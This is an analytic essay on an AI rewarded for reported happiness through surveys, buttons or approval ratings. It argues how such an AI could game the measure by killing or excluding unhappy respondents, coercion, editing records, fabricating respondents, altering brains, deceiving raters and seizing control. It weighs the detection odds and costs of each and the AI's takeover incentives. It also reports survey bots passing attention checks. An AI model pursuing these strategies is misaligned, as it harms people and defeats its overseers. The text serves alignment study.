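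Counting missing answers as 0 gives the AI a reason to stop Ana from refusing to answer, because a refusal now lowers the score more than an answer of 2 does.

Some other formulas are worse than all three. If the office told the AI to minimise the number of people who answer below 5, an empty roster would be a perfect result. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes the same problem with a machine built to minimise suffering, which would look for a way to kill all humans painlessly.

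### Removing the unhappy

Average utilitarianism holds that we should make average happiness as high as possible. Long before anyone proposed giving an AI an average to maximise, philosophers objected that this theory requires killing people who are less happy than average. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, lists seven earlier writers who made this objection, including the economist James Meade and the philosophers Robert Nozick and Peter Singer. In Hurka's own example, almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year, on a scale where the best anyone manages today is 10. One man enjoys only 900. He is far happier than anyone today, but he lowers the average, so the theory requires killing him.

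Hurka's main point is that this happens only in some versions of the theory. One version averages happiness over everyone alive at each moment and then adds up those averages. Another adds up the happiness in each person's whole life and then averages those totals over everyone who ever lives. In the second version, killing the man lowers his lifetime total but his life still counts, so the average falls.

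The same choice arises in a survey. Suppose Ana would answer 6 every year for the next ten years and her neighbour would answer 8. An office that takes the mean each year and adds up the ten means gets 70 if both live and 80 if Ana dies before the first survey. An office that adds up each person's answers first and then averages the two totals gets 70 if both live and 40 if Ana dies. National surveys normally take a new mean each year from whoever is alive and willing to answer, which is dangerous because the score can rise when people who report below-average happiness die.

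The safer order also has a flaw. Hurka imagines that lives up to now have contained 100,000 units of happiness on average, and that future lives will contain 90,000 because the climate has become slightly less pleasant. Averaging over whole lives then requires people to stop having children, even though the children would be very happy. A survey AI using this rule would have a reason to prevent the births of people it expected to give below-average answers.

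Grill calls the objection about killing "Early Death" and notes that philosophers still raise it. His reply is to value lives by the well-being in them as a whole, but he shows that this isn't enough if people drop off the list when they die. He imagines two people. The first lives to 80 and has a lifetime well-being of 90. The second can live to 80 with a lifetime well-being of 50, or die at 70 with 48. Suppose each life counts in every year in which the person is alive:

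both live to 80: 80 × (90 + 50)/2 = 5,600

the second dies at 70: 70 × (90 + 48)/2 + 10 × 90 = 5,730

The early death makes the second person's life worse and nobody else's better, yet it adds 130 to the score. Grill solves this by counting each life once, in the year it begins. A statistics office could copy this by enrolling people at birth and never removing them from the roster.

Grill also thinks it unfortunate that people state the objection in terms of killing, because killing usually has bad side effects. In the example of ten people, killing the one who answered 2 raises the mean to 6.44. But if grief and fear take half a point off each of the other nine answers, the mean falls to 5.94, lower than at the start. An AI might therefore prefer less noticeable kinds of selection, such as deleting the unhappy person's telephone number so that the survey can't reach them.

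Medical researchers face an accidental version of this problem. When patients die before a trial measures their quality of life, statisticians call this "truncation due to death", and *Prioritizing attributes of approaches to analyzing patient-centered outcomes* warns that ignoring it can make the results biased or misleading. Kahan, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Treatment estimands in clinical trials of patients hospitalised for COVID-19* that patients who die early spend fewer days on a ventilator, so a treatment that kills more people can look more effective when judged by ventilator days.

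Kahan and colleagues advise against comparing only the survivors. To measure the benefit to patients, they recommend scoring a death as a bad outcome, much as Hibbard wanted his AI to count the dead as maximally unhappy. They admit that this makes the numbers harder to interpret, because if every dead patient counts as having spent 28 days in hospital, a two-day difference between treatments no longer means a difference of two days actually spent in hospital. Counting the dead as zeros would complicate a happiness score in the same way, but that seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of removing the AI's motive to kill people.

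Selection effects appear in medical trials even though hardly anyone there is trying to exploit them. *Quality of Life Analysis in SRC + HIPEC Patients*, which followed cancer patients after surgery, cautions that an apparent partial recovery in their answers may be due to healthier survivors staying in the study.

### What makes something a report

AI can already fabricate convincing survey answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that fills in questionnaires on its own, and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human. According to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), the program passed about 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. The same overview cites work in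 which a small number of invented responses was enough to influence a polling estimate. In a survey of 1,000 people with a mean score of 6, adding 50 invented scores of 10 would raise the mean to about 6.19.

It is less clear how often anyone does this. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, which found that fewer than 1% contained text a machine had probably written. At a 13th company, the figure was around 16% of 400 responses. The survey company Prolific paid for the study and made the detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and conflates several different risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, so they published it themselves. They disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another used to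 advise it.

Commercial AI agents have also been unreliable at faking survey responses. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes 270 attempts to have such agents complete surveys. Some agents refused on ethical grounds, with one objecting that surveys usually ask for personal opinions. Perplexity's agent completed one survey in 7 of 30 attempts, and each time it chose the answer saying that it couldn't guarantee it wouldn't use AI. It also gave itself away by pasting its answers into the form. So the low rates may mostly reflect how little most people gain from faking a survey and how obliging current agents are. An AI that maximised the score would have a much stronger motive to fake responses and would avoid detectable behaviour such as pasting.

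The office has to define forgeries as well as catch them. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, raises this difficulty for an imaginary AI that maximises the number of paperclips, asking whether staples, clips 20 nanometres long or clips in a computer simulation would count. He points out that the AI would be much less threatening if a paperclip had to have a realistic chance of holding paper, because the AI would then have to leave some paper and people in the world.

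An AI told to maximise reported happiness also needs a definition of a report. A recording of a person rating their happiness "ten" might count, and so might a program that has learned to talk like that person, or the person talking in their sleep. The obvious way to exclude the recording and the program is to count a report only if it comes from somebody who has experiences and is describing them. If the AI accepted that definition, it could not raise its score by inventing respondents without experiences.

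But the office would have to turn the definition into something a computer can check. It could require a living human body, which officials can verify by visiting. This would wrongly exclude any machine that did have feelings, and would still admit Ana's answer under threat. It could test whether respondents talk convincingly about their feelings, but Westwood's program shows that this proves little. Or it could look for the physical processes that produce experience, but scientists don't agree on what those are. Each check is a stand-in for experience, and the AI would look for the easiest way to pass it.

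Even a perfect check wouldn't keep the AI focused on people like Ana. Muehlhauser and Helm expect that a powerful machine told to maximise pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible. If the instruction counted anything that works as a reward signal, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds and maximise each one's signal. An AI scored on a sum of genuine reports could likewise create enormous numbers of simple beings that feel happy and say so. This wouldn't be fabrication, because their reports would be genuine, and only the fixed roster would rule it out.

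### Whether frightened people are dependable

Coercion works only if people comply, and they have strong reasons not to. A threatened person may refuse, run away, break down, or panic and give the wrong answer. Suppose each threatened person answers 10 with probability c and otherwise answers 0 in protest. The expected mean is then 10c, so coercion raises the score more than making everyone one point happier if c is above 0.69. This would hold even if nearly a third of the people threatened defied the AI.

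Editing is a stronger alternative to coercion because it produces scores of ten without anyone's cooperation. Nobody else has to know about it, and the same line of code can change ten records or a thousand. Threats become riskier as the number of people threatened grows. If each person has an independent 1% chance of getting word to someone who can stop the AI, threatening ten people exposes the plan about 10% of the time, and threatening a thousand exposes it almost every time. Bribery is safer than threats, since someone who takes money for a false answer has a reason to keep quiet, but the AI has to keep paying.

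Coercion has one advantage over editing, which is that it is harder to detect by checking answers with the respondents. If the office telephones a hundred people whose answers were edited, it will notice that the scores on file are too high. People often give a slightly different answer the second time, but a hundred of them won't all give a lower one by chance. Threatened people will confirm their 10s for as long as they believe the threat. The AI may also be able to confirm an invented respondent's 10 by telephone, but not to an official who visits in person.

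So coercion is most useful to an AI that can reach people but can't alter the record, for instance because an independent body collects paper forms and counts them by hand. Even then, a sufficiently capable AI could do without people's cooperation. If it could control Ana's hand, much as Yudkowsky expected an AI to wire faces into smiles, it could make her write a 10 without frightening her, though that answer would be a forgery.

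### Faking the record or altering the person

The AI could also change Ana so that she sincerely answers 10. Hibbard conceded in 2012 that his own proposed AI would do something like this. A crude form of this method already exists, and one of the few published cases includes scores out of ten.

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Doctors had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. While resetting the device, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked the patient to rate his well-being from 1 to 10. At 1 volt he answered about 2, and at 2 volts he answered 3. At 4 volts he answered 10 and felt no anxiety. At 5 volts he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and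 his anxiety rose to 7 out of 10. They settled on 3 volts, and Synofzik refused when the patient asked for more the next day.

This was one patient, rating his feelings at that moment to the doctor who was turning the dial, so we can infer little from it about how he would have judged his life as a whole a year later. An older case in the same extract suggests that stimulation might not be good for respondents, so an AI that used it would have to keep them healthy enough to answer the survey. An American woman with chronic pain could control her own electrode and found the stimulation erotic. Over two years she neglected her family and her hygiene, developed heart trouble and got an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

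Nautilus reports that the equipment costs $20,000, the operation and hospital care another $50,000 to $100,000, and a new battery $5,000 every three to five years. Treating 50 million people would therefore cost between $3.5 trillion and $6 trillion before the first change of batteries, while changing 50 million numbers in a database costs almost nothing.

That comparison leaves out the cost of keeping the fake record in place. Unhappy people notice that the official figures don't match their lives, and they complain, vote and hire auditors. People who have sincerely become happy have no such reason to dispute the survey. If altering one person costs $95,000 plus $1,250 a year for batteries, then over 40 years of surveys alteration costs about $3,600 per person per year. It is cheaper than faking only if defending the false record costs more than that. Faking is probably cheaper than today's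 surgery, but if the AI invented a drug that did the same job for $100 a year, alteration could easily be cheaper.

Muehlhauser and Helm argue that altering people would also be easier than giving them what they want. They think a machine told to maximise the satisfaction of human desires could probably do better by rewiring everyone to be perfectly satisfied lying quietly on the ground than by building and maintaining a utopia. One reason is that people's preferences are inconsistent, so no possible world would satisfy them all. Another is that people compete. If Ana and a colleague want the same promotion, the machine can satisfy only one of them, unless it changes what they want.

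Their argument is convincing about utopias, but their machine has only two options because its goal concerns what people actually desire. They explicitly exclude systems that aim at a reward signal and could hijack it. An AI scored on reports can also fake the record, and it will alter people mainly when something stops fake reports from counting, such as an audit or a scoring method like the one described earlier, which treats answers as evidence about how people feel. As the office gets better at rejecting false answers, the AI has more reason to change the people who answer.

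### How the order changes as the AI gets stronger

Suppose a method of cheating scores 10 if nobody discovers it and 0 if somebody does. If the probability of discovery is d, the expected score is 10 × (1 − d), which is higher than the 6.9 from honest work when d is below 0.31. A stronger AI would also be better at honest work, and if it could raise the mean to 8 that way, d would have to be below 0.2. Greater ability therefore delays the switch to cheating a little, but is unlikely to prevent it, because it also makes the AI harder to catch and honest work never reaches 10.

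A weak AI that only drafts letters and schedules interviews for the statistics office would almost certainly get caught if it tried to rewrite the database. Its best plan is to do its job reasonably well and skew the selection of respondents too slightly to look like fraud. For example, it might call contented households up to five times before giving up, but miserable ones only once. Governments and firms with survey targets have found similar methods.

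An AI that can break into computers, but can't stop people from switching it off, has better options. Editing works best if nobody checks the file against the respondents. Fabrication works best in an online survey with an open roster, where the office never expected to meet its respondents. Coercion and killing would be poor choices at this level, because coercion creates witnesses and killing leads to investigations. Alteration is too expensive, and a few million operations would be hard to hide.

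If nobody can stop the AI, discovery no longer matters, and the ranking depends on the resources each method needs, how long its effects last and how high it can push the score. Selection can raise a mean with few resources, but the gain is fragile. If only one person remains on the roster and she has a bad year, the score falls. Coercion needs permanent supervision, and even altered people need food, doctors and new batteries. An edited record needs only a working computer and protection against anyone or anything that might change it back, so editing ranks first for a mean or a fixed roster, unless the AI requires answers from real people. In that case, alteration should beat coercion in the long run, because contented people don't have to be watched.

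If the score is the sum of all reports, and that sum is just a total stored in memory, editing again raises it most. A standard 64-bit memory location that allows negative numbers can hold a whole number up to about 9.2 × 10^18. Writing that number once gives the same score as inventing about 920 quadrillion people who all answer 10. If the score isn't just a stored total, a powerful AI would prefer whatever adds reports fastest, which seems to mean inventing respondents until it runs out of matter and energy.

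## How a survey, a button and an approval signal differ, and whether people survive

An AI that can invent its own respondents has no obvious use for real ones like Ana. How soon it could do without her depends on whether it maximises survey answers, button presses or an approval signal. The same strong optimiser could be given any of the three. In each case it starts with little power and is closely watched, later becomes able to influence the people who report, and finally becomes impossible to stop.

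### Names, samples and dates

A weak AI would find it hard to learn how to cheat on an annual survey, because it gets little feedback. If the survey covers 1,000 people and their answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, chance will typically put the mean off by about 0.06. A trick that added 0.02 would be too small to detect in one survey, and the AI would have to wait a year to try it again.

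Once the AI can influence respondents, it matters when it finds out who they are. Say the office picks 1,000 people from a population of 50 million, and the AI has $100 million to spend on cheering people up. That is $2 for everybody, or $100,000 for each respondent if the AI sees the list in advance. With the list, it pays off Ana's debts and gives nothing to her neighbour, who wasn't picked. If the office drew the names on the morning of the interviews, the AI would have to spread its efforts over the whole population.

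Fixed dates cause a similar problem. If the interviews always take place in October, the AI does best to pay out tax refunds in September and close hospitals in November. Holding interviews on random days throughout the year would make this much harder.

If nobody can stop the AI, it can fill in the names and dates itself, using Ana's identity number without needing Ana. An official could visit her to check that she exists, but an AI this powerful could also control what the official reports. Her name then protects her only if the AI's objective counts only answers from the real Ana.

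### A button doesn't need a finger

If people report happiness by pressing a button, even a weak AI can easily cheat. If Ana presses it three times a day, when she notices that she is happy, an hourly reminder might raise that to sixteen. A prize for the street with the most presses might raise it further. The AI could do both without breaking into anything or frightening anyone, and it would see the results the same day.

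A more capable AI can use a machine to press the button instead of relying on Ana. A machine that presses ten times a second makes 864,000 presses a day, as many as 54,000 people pressing once in each of their 16 waking hours. If the designers limited each device to one press an hour, the AI could build a machine for every device. If people carried dials instead of buttons, the AI could tape each dial at its maximum.

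*Reward button alignment*, an online essay, examines a simpler arrangement in which an operator rewards the AI for doing what it was asked by pressing a single button on a wall. The AI in the essay is "brain-like": it learns from rewards and plans using a model of the world. The essay compares the button to an addictive drug and predicts that a few presses would make the AI want more, provided it can see the operator pressing.

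This is relevant to Turner's doubt that trained systems come to pursue their reward. A press is conspicuous and comes just before every reward, so a learning system can easily connect the two. Nothing so conspicuous happens when Ana's life is going well. The button therefore seems the most likely of the three versions to produce a system that wants what its designers scored, even if it doesn't care about the number in its memory.

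One reader of the essay objected that human addicts often want to stop wanting their drug, or want a better one, so a clever AI might also end up with some stranger goal. The reply was that addicts have other desires that compete with the drug, whereas designers could remove the AI's other drives first. And an AI that pressed other red buttons would get no reward, so it would lose interest in them. This reasoning works for mistakes the AI can learn from, but according to the essay, it is hard to predict what the AI would do when a decision is irreversible, as a takeover might be.

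Until then, the AI could be very useful. In the essay's example, an operator gives it an account containing $100,000 and promises to press the button if the operator can later withdraw $1 billion from that account. The operator waits a year before pressing the button, while lawyers and accountants check for lawbreaking. A government could similarly promise to press the button if Ana was still satisfied a year after the AI's work ended.

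The essay nevertheless calls the plan terrible, because it works only until the AI finds an easier way to get the button pressed. The AI might then force people to press it over and over, drug them so that they want to, or build a robot to do it. Its choice would depend on exactly what goal it had learned. If the goal was to see a person press the button, for example, building a robot wouldn't achieve it.

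### Asking permission and preventing complaints

With an approval signal, the AI's good behaviour during training can look especially reassuring. People would ask a new AI to knit a sweater or design a house before asking it to make humanity happy. They would rate it badly for knitting the smallest object that counts as a sweater, and well for showing them plans before building. By the time they asked it to make people happy, it would have a long habit of asking permission, and its makers would have scrapped any system that took instructions too literally.

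The reward-button argument is a reply to this. The ratings fit the rule "do what people want" and the rule "don't let anyone enter a bad rating" equally well. While the system is weak, it can follow the second rule only by pleasing people, so it asks permission, and its makers see the same good behaviour under either rule. Once it is powerful enough, it can prevent bad ratings by threatening Ana, disconnecting her keyboard or taking over the button.

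*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* makes a similar point about Alex, an imaginary AI that understands how its developers train it. While humans are in control, Alex gets the most reward by always appearing safe. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the user of an imaginary wish-granting machine has an emergency button to press if he regrets his wish. The machine treats a press as an extremely bad outcome and steers towards futures in which it never happens, so a burning beam kills the user as he reaches for the button.

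The reward-button argument doesn't show that every polite system will turn on its makers. A realistic system may settle early on the idea that reward means doing what people want, and would then reject a plan to seize the ratings, much as Turner expects of his robot. But we can't tell from ratings alone which idea the system has settled on, so years of polite requests are weak evidence of safety.

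Even before the AI can block a bad rating, it can influence what the rater believes. Ana rates a pension plan today on how good it looks, but won't find out for twenty years whether it worked. The AI can get a good rating by controlling what she sees, without access to the record. *Reward button alignment* considers asking an AI for a plan to make future AIs safe and pressing the button if the plan is convincing. Experts already disagree about which safety plans would work, and nobody can check one the way accountants can check whether there is $1 billion in the bank, so the AI could earn its reward with a plan that wouldn't work.

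How far ahead the AI plans depends on how many ratings it adds up. Suppose honest replies to Ana earn 0.8 on average, where 1 is a thumbs up. The AI could spend one conversation persuading her to distrust other sources of advice. That conversation would earn 0.5, but it would raise each later rating to 0.95. The AI loses 0.3 once and gains 0.15 each time afterwards, so its total is higher from the third later rating onwards. If it counts only the current rating, it has no reason to persuade her.

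The same calculation applies to a takeover. If the AI lost a whole day's ratings while seizing the rating system, and every later rating were 1 instead of 0.8, it would make up the loss in four more days. An AI that added up a month of ratings would find the takeover well worth attempting, provided it was likely to succeed.

### When an AI would keep people

An AI that nobody can stop will keep people only if that raises its expected score. Take a mean, which can't go above 10. The AI then wants the best possible chance of holding the score at 10, so it keeps people if

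P(holding 10 with people) > P(holding 10 without people)

People can interfere with the AI, which lowers the left-hand side. Their presence can make up for this only if the score depends on living people. Even then, the AI has no need of them if something easier to manage passes as a person. So it will keep people as reporters only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The scoring rule counts only reports from living human beings.
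2. Nothing cheaper or safer than a living human being can satisfy that rule.

With a sum, the AI compares the number of reports that each use of its resources produces, but the conditions are the same.

A survey fails the first condition if the score is calculated from whatever is in the file. It meets both conditions if the rule counts only answers from the real, living people on a fixed roster, because nobody else can take Ana's place. The AI would then try to keep her alive as long as it could, perhaps for centuries. But if the roster is open to any living human, the AI can replace her with somebody easier to please.

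An ordinary button fails both. The designers could add a fingerprint reader that also checks for warmth and a pulse, but a lump of living tissue with Ana's fingerprint might pass, in which case the AI would not need the rest of her.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so a developer may have good reasons to let the approval signal include ratings from a program that predicts what people would say. The AI then doesn't need human raters, even though approval seems to require somebody who can understand an action and judge it. If only human ratings count, the AI still needs people, specifically people who approve of everything.

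| Version | Cheapest capture | Role left for humans | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Change the file of answers | None, unless only answers from real people count | People are an obstacle; under a strict fixed roster, the AI keeps those on it alive |
| Button | Build a machine that presses it | None, unless only a human press counts | Machines do the pressing; under a strict rule, the AI keeps people who press constantly |
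| Approval signal | Control what raters see, then enter the ratings directly | None, unless only human judgements count | Programs do the rating; under a strict rule, the AI keeps raters who approve of everything |

The outcomes in the table assume an unstoppable AI with a long horizon. Even such an AI might leave people alone if removing them were riskier for it than avoiding them. One suggestion is that an AI that cared only about its button would put it on a spaceship with a large battery and fly somewhere nobody would look. If fighting humanity had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, and fleeing had only a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody would catch up later, the AI would do better to leave.

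But people who had built one such AI could build another, and the second might seek out the first. An AI that kept adding protection to its button, as Cohen and colleagues expect, would also need far more energy than a battery holds. The spaceship is possible, but people would be relying on the AI's estimate of two small risks.

### How the survivors would live

If the AI kept people, it would need them alive, able to report and unable to interfere. It could achieve a perfect mean score with a handful of people, including a few extra in case of accidents. If it were maximising the sum of scores instead, it would keep as many people as it could, using as few resources as possible on each.

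The type of report would affect how people spent their days. If the survey were annual, respondents would need to be awake and coherent only for the interview, so an AI that could keep them safely unconscious might do so for the other 364 days. People with buttons would press them for as long as they could stay awake. Raters would watch the AI perform quick, trivial actions and approve each one. *Reward button alignment* suggests that an AI might "domesticate" humans into a species that looks much like us and loves pressing buttons.

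Surviving people might well be happy. Contented people need less guarding than frightened ones, and if the rule requires sincere reports, the AI has to make people feel satisfied as well as say so. According to the essay, the button carries a very low risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. That seems plausible for the distant future, when people are either content or no longer exist. The estimate is less reassuring about the period before that, when the AI can threaten people but can't yet alter or replace them.

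### Limits and doubts that might protect people

After the mean reaches its maximum of 10, the AI would still gain by making that score more secure, as Cohen argued. A lower target has the same problem. Suppose the office gives full marks for any mean of 7 or more. If honest work has a 95% chance of reaching 7 and controlling the file has a 99.9% chance, a strong optimiser will control the file.

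Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes "mild optimization", where an AI asked to paint one car pink does so without trying very hard to maximise its car-painting score. This would protect people, but it requires both a limit on the score and a different kind of optimiser.

A cap is more useful if the AI gets most of the available value early. *Reward button alignment* quotes a scheme from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) that replaces the button with secret number sequences, called tokens. The AI is built to want these tokens and can't forge them. The operators hand out tokens while the AI cooperates and destroy them if it tries to seize them. The first token provides 99% of all the value the AI could ever get, the second 99% of what remains, and so on.

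In Bostrom's example, cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next token, and rebelling carries at least a 2% risk. If all the tokens together are worth 1, and the risk stays below 1% for each, cooperation is worth at least 0.99. Rebellion is worth at most

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802

where the 0.01 is everything the AI could get from later tokens. So it cooperates. But Bostrom points out that the AI may not trust its operators. If it sees a 5% risk that they will forget, change their minds or die before paying, cooperation is worth about 0.95, and a theft of all the tokens with a 3% risk of failure is worth 0.97. The operators also have to judge whether the AI has really served them, so it could still earn tokens by deceiving them. The essay considers tokens only slightly better than a button on a wall, and adds that researchers no longer expect to be able to give an AI an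 exact final goal.

A short planning horizon would remove much of an AI's motive for a takeover, and The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* raises the possibility of banning artificial agents that plan over the long term. A short horizon would be easiest to impose with an approval signal, since each rating can stand alone, and feasible with a button, which responds within minutes, but much harder with a survey. If a hospital takes five years to build, an AI needs a horizon of more than five years to gain from building it, and that may also be long enough to plan and profit from a takeover. This difficulty matters because a survey with a strict fixed roster otherwise gives Ana her best chance of survival.

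The AI might also be unsure what counts as a report. Suppose it is 99% sure that edited answers count, and thinks there is a 1% chance that only answers from living people do. If it edits the file and removes everyone, it has a 1% chance of failing. If it instead edits the file and keeps a few contented people who answer 10, it succeeds under either definition unless they interfere. If the chance of interference is 0.1%, it should keep them.

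If the AI is maximising the sum of reported happiness, the same doubt about whether invented reports count doesn't protect anyone. If an invented respondent takes a millionth of the resources a human one does, the AI will spend its resources on humans only if it thinks the chance that invented reports count is below one in a million.

The AI's doubt about what counts might not last, either. It can have a machine press the button and see whether a reward arrives. Testing an invented survey answer might take a year. Such tests can't show what the designers meant by "report", but the AI can ask them.

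*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a dispute about whether this kind of uncertainty keeps an AI safe. CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, wants AIs to be uncertain about what people prefer, so that they keep consulting us. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute replies that this won't work. In the article's example, an AI is certain that it should make paperclips but unsure of humanity's favourite colour, so it guesses blue and covers the universe in blue paperclips. The survey AI could similarly be unsure which reports count but certain that it should maximise them, and it would stop needing the designers once they had nothing more to tell it.

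A designer could instead try to make the AI interpret "report" narrowly, using what Arbital calls a conservative concept boundary. For example, an AI shown some burritos would draw a fairly simple boundary that includes them and as little else as possible. If all the example reports came from living adults who answered an interviewer freely, a narrow boundary should exclude robots, recordings and edited files. It would also exclude Ana's answer under threat, but only if the AI treated "freely" as part of what the examples had in common.

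## What governments and firms do when judged by surveys

Governments and firms are much less powerful than the AI in these arguments, but some already depend on statistics and ratings they can influence. Their conduct gives some evidence about which methods people try first and what stops them from going further.

### How a government could raise its happiness index

Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Political economy of happiness*, imagine a democracy that has made a national happiness index its official goal, and whose voters judge the government's overall performance by that index. A government that expects to win the next election anyway needn't respond, but one that fears losing has a strong reason to raise the index before the vote. Frey and Gallus sort its possible responses into desirable, dubious and illegitimate ones.

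The desirable responses improve people's lives. A government can reduce unemployment, which makes people who lose their jobs much less satisfied and worries those still in work. It can also hold down inflation and improve schools, and it can stop subsidising commuting, since people with longer commutes tend to be less happy.

A government judged by surveys can raise reported happiness in dubious ways, starting with propaganda about how well things are going. It can move questions about politics to the end of the survey, because people report less happiness after answering them, and hold the interviews in spring or on Valentine's Day. It can leave out prisoners, immigrants and the mentally ill but count visitors. It can send reminders to contented people who don't reply, but not to people in poor districts. It can also discard very low answers as outliers, claiming that the people who gave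 them weren't taking the survey seriously.

Together, these small steps can noticeably raise the mean. Suppose 1,000 people answer and the mean is 6. The office leaves out 20 prisoners and patients whose answers average 3, and discards 30 "outliers" that average 0.5. It then sends reminders to contented people who hadn't replied, and 100 of them answer 8. The mean is now about 6.4, although nobody's life has changed and every answer counted is genuine.

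If that isn't enough, the government can adopt a different index and call it an improvement, or it could even hand out a pill that makes people happier. Frey and Gallus think the pill is less outlandish than it sounds, because many people already take coffee, alcohol or Ritalin. It fits oddly in the dubious group, since it would change how people feel as well as what they report. The grouping is based on what politicians may properly do in a democracy, and an AI that ranked plans by expected S would have no reason to follow it.

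The illegitimate responses are deleting unhappy answers and inventing happy ones, which is easier when there are no paper forms to compare with the data file. The list omits coercion only because the analysis covers democracies. According to a footnote, dictatorships keep their support partly through open or hidden threats.

### Respondents who have something to gain

Once the index matters, respondents have reasons to distort it too. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, give the example of a left-wing person living under a right-wing government, who understates her happiness to show her disapproval. Supporters of the government overstate their happiness, so nobody can tell in advance whether the index will rise or fall. That depends on how many people are on each side and how much they misreport.

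People can distort statistics about happiness more easily than statistics about spending. Frey (2012), in *Happiness And Public Policies*, points out that to distort spending figures they would have to buy things they don't want, whereas they can lie about their happiness with no penalty except perhaps a slightly guilty conscience. But if Ana answers 4 instead of 7 in a survey of 1,000 people, she lowers the mean by only 0.003, which gives her little reason to lie. Still, people vote in elections that their own vote is very unlikely to decide, so some may lie in surveys too.

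Money could give people a stronger motive to misreport. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, imagines a state that shares out tax revenue partly according to how satisfied people are in each region. If unhappy regions got more, their residents would gain by understating their satisfaction. He knows of no way to measure well-being that would make honesty each respondent's best strategy. A government could also raise reported satisfaction by promising a new swimming pool to every town with a mean score above 8. An AI told to maximise reported happiness could offer the same kind of public bribe.

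### What officials and sellers have done

The argument so far rests on incentives. Frey and Gallus acknowledge that there is "only scant literature" on how far governments manipulate data, but they also say that manipulation seems to be the rule.

In some documented cases, governments have distorted the statistics they are judged by. In 2012 *The Economist* reported that Argentina's official inflation rate was 9.7% when the true rate was close to 24%. A 2010 European Commission report found "deliberate misreporting of figures" in Greece's deficit and debt statistics. Several governments have lowered their unemployment rates by no longer counting the long-term unemployed.

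*Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) also gives the example of countries that wanted to adopt the euro. The rules limited a country's budget deficit to 3% of national income and its public debt to 60%. Many governments, most notably those of Greece and Italy, met the limits with accounting tricks that complied with the wording of the rules but defeated their purpose. Politicians seem to prefer changing a definition to forging a number, probably because they can defend the new definition if anyone notices.

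None of these cases involves a happiness survey. They also don't show how common manipulation is, since successful frauds stay hidden and honest statistics rarely make the news. Frey and Gallus expect a happiness index to be manipulated more than inflation or unemployment figures, because voters would concentrate on one number and nobody can observe the feelings behind it. The first reason is persuasive, but the second is weaker because another organisation can ask a different sample the same question. If both surveys had 1,000 respondents and a standard deviation of 2 points, chance would rarely make their means differ by more than about 0.18 points. A government that had added half a point would have to explain the gap, though it might attribute it to having surveyed by telephone when the other organisation used the web.

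Sellers put pressure on the people who rate them. Some car dealers, whose manufacturers reward good survey scores, tell buyers that anything below full marks counts as a failure. A buyer who would have given 8 out of 10 then gives 10 as a favour to the salesperson. She isn't exactly lying, because the dealer has told her that 10 means "acceptable". When the manufacturer sends the survey straight to the buyer, the dealer can't edit the answers, so coaching the buyer is the easiest way left to raise the score. The evidence on coaching is mostly anecdotal and doesn't establish how many points it adds.

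### Software that fills in surveys

Fabricating survey answers has become much easier since Frey and Gallus wrote, but people were already doing it by hand for money. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes finding social networks where people exchanged advice on getting into paid surveys. Much of what looked like automated answering came from people abroad who spoke little English.

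Software can fake survey responses in large numbers. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey about foot care that opened in September 2025. The researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of them.

Westwood's program, which passed nearly all the standard attention checks in 2025, uses an ordinary language model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The program gives the model an invented person's age, income and education, and a memory of its earlier answers. The program then moves the mouse and types with occasional mistakes. One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also declined almost 98% of tasks that would have revealed unusual ability, such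 as reciting the American constitution.

When Westwood added one instruction telling the program to favour the Republican Party, the share of its invented respondents who approved of President Trump rose from 34% to 98%, while the parties they said they belonged to hardly changed. He calculated that adding between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 election. Those polls had about 1,600 respondents on average, and the race was close. In a happiness survey of that size, the same number of invented respondents would barely change the average, even if they all gave a score of 10.

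Newer work suggests that researchers can still catch most of these programs. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to see which tests humans pass. Five worked well: one checked for unnatural typing, one asked a question few people could answer, two hid instructions in text that only a machine would read, and one was a commercial bot detector. The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms and gave it to several kinds of AI agent.

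| Who or what answered | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People in person | 2.4% |
| Respondents on Prolific, the best platform | 6.0% |
| Respondents on MTurk, the worst platform | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents with short instructions | 100% |
| Six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey | 100% |
| One agent whose designer knew the tests | 0% (four tests only) |

Some of the online respondents who failed may have been humans who pasted in text or looked up answers, so 41% is not a measured rate of AI use. MTurk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than in-person respondents did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Zhang and colleagues removed the suspicious responses.

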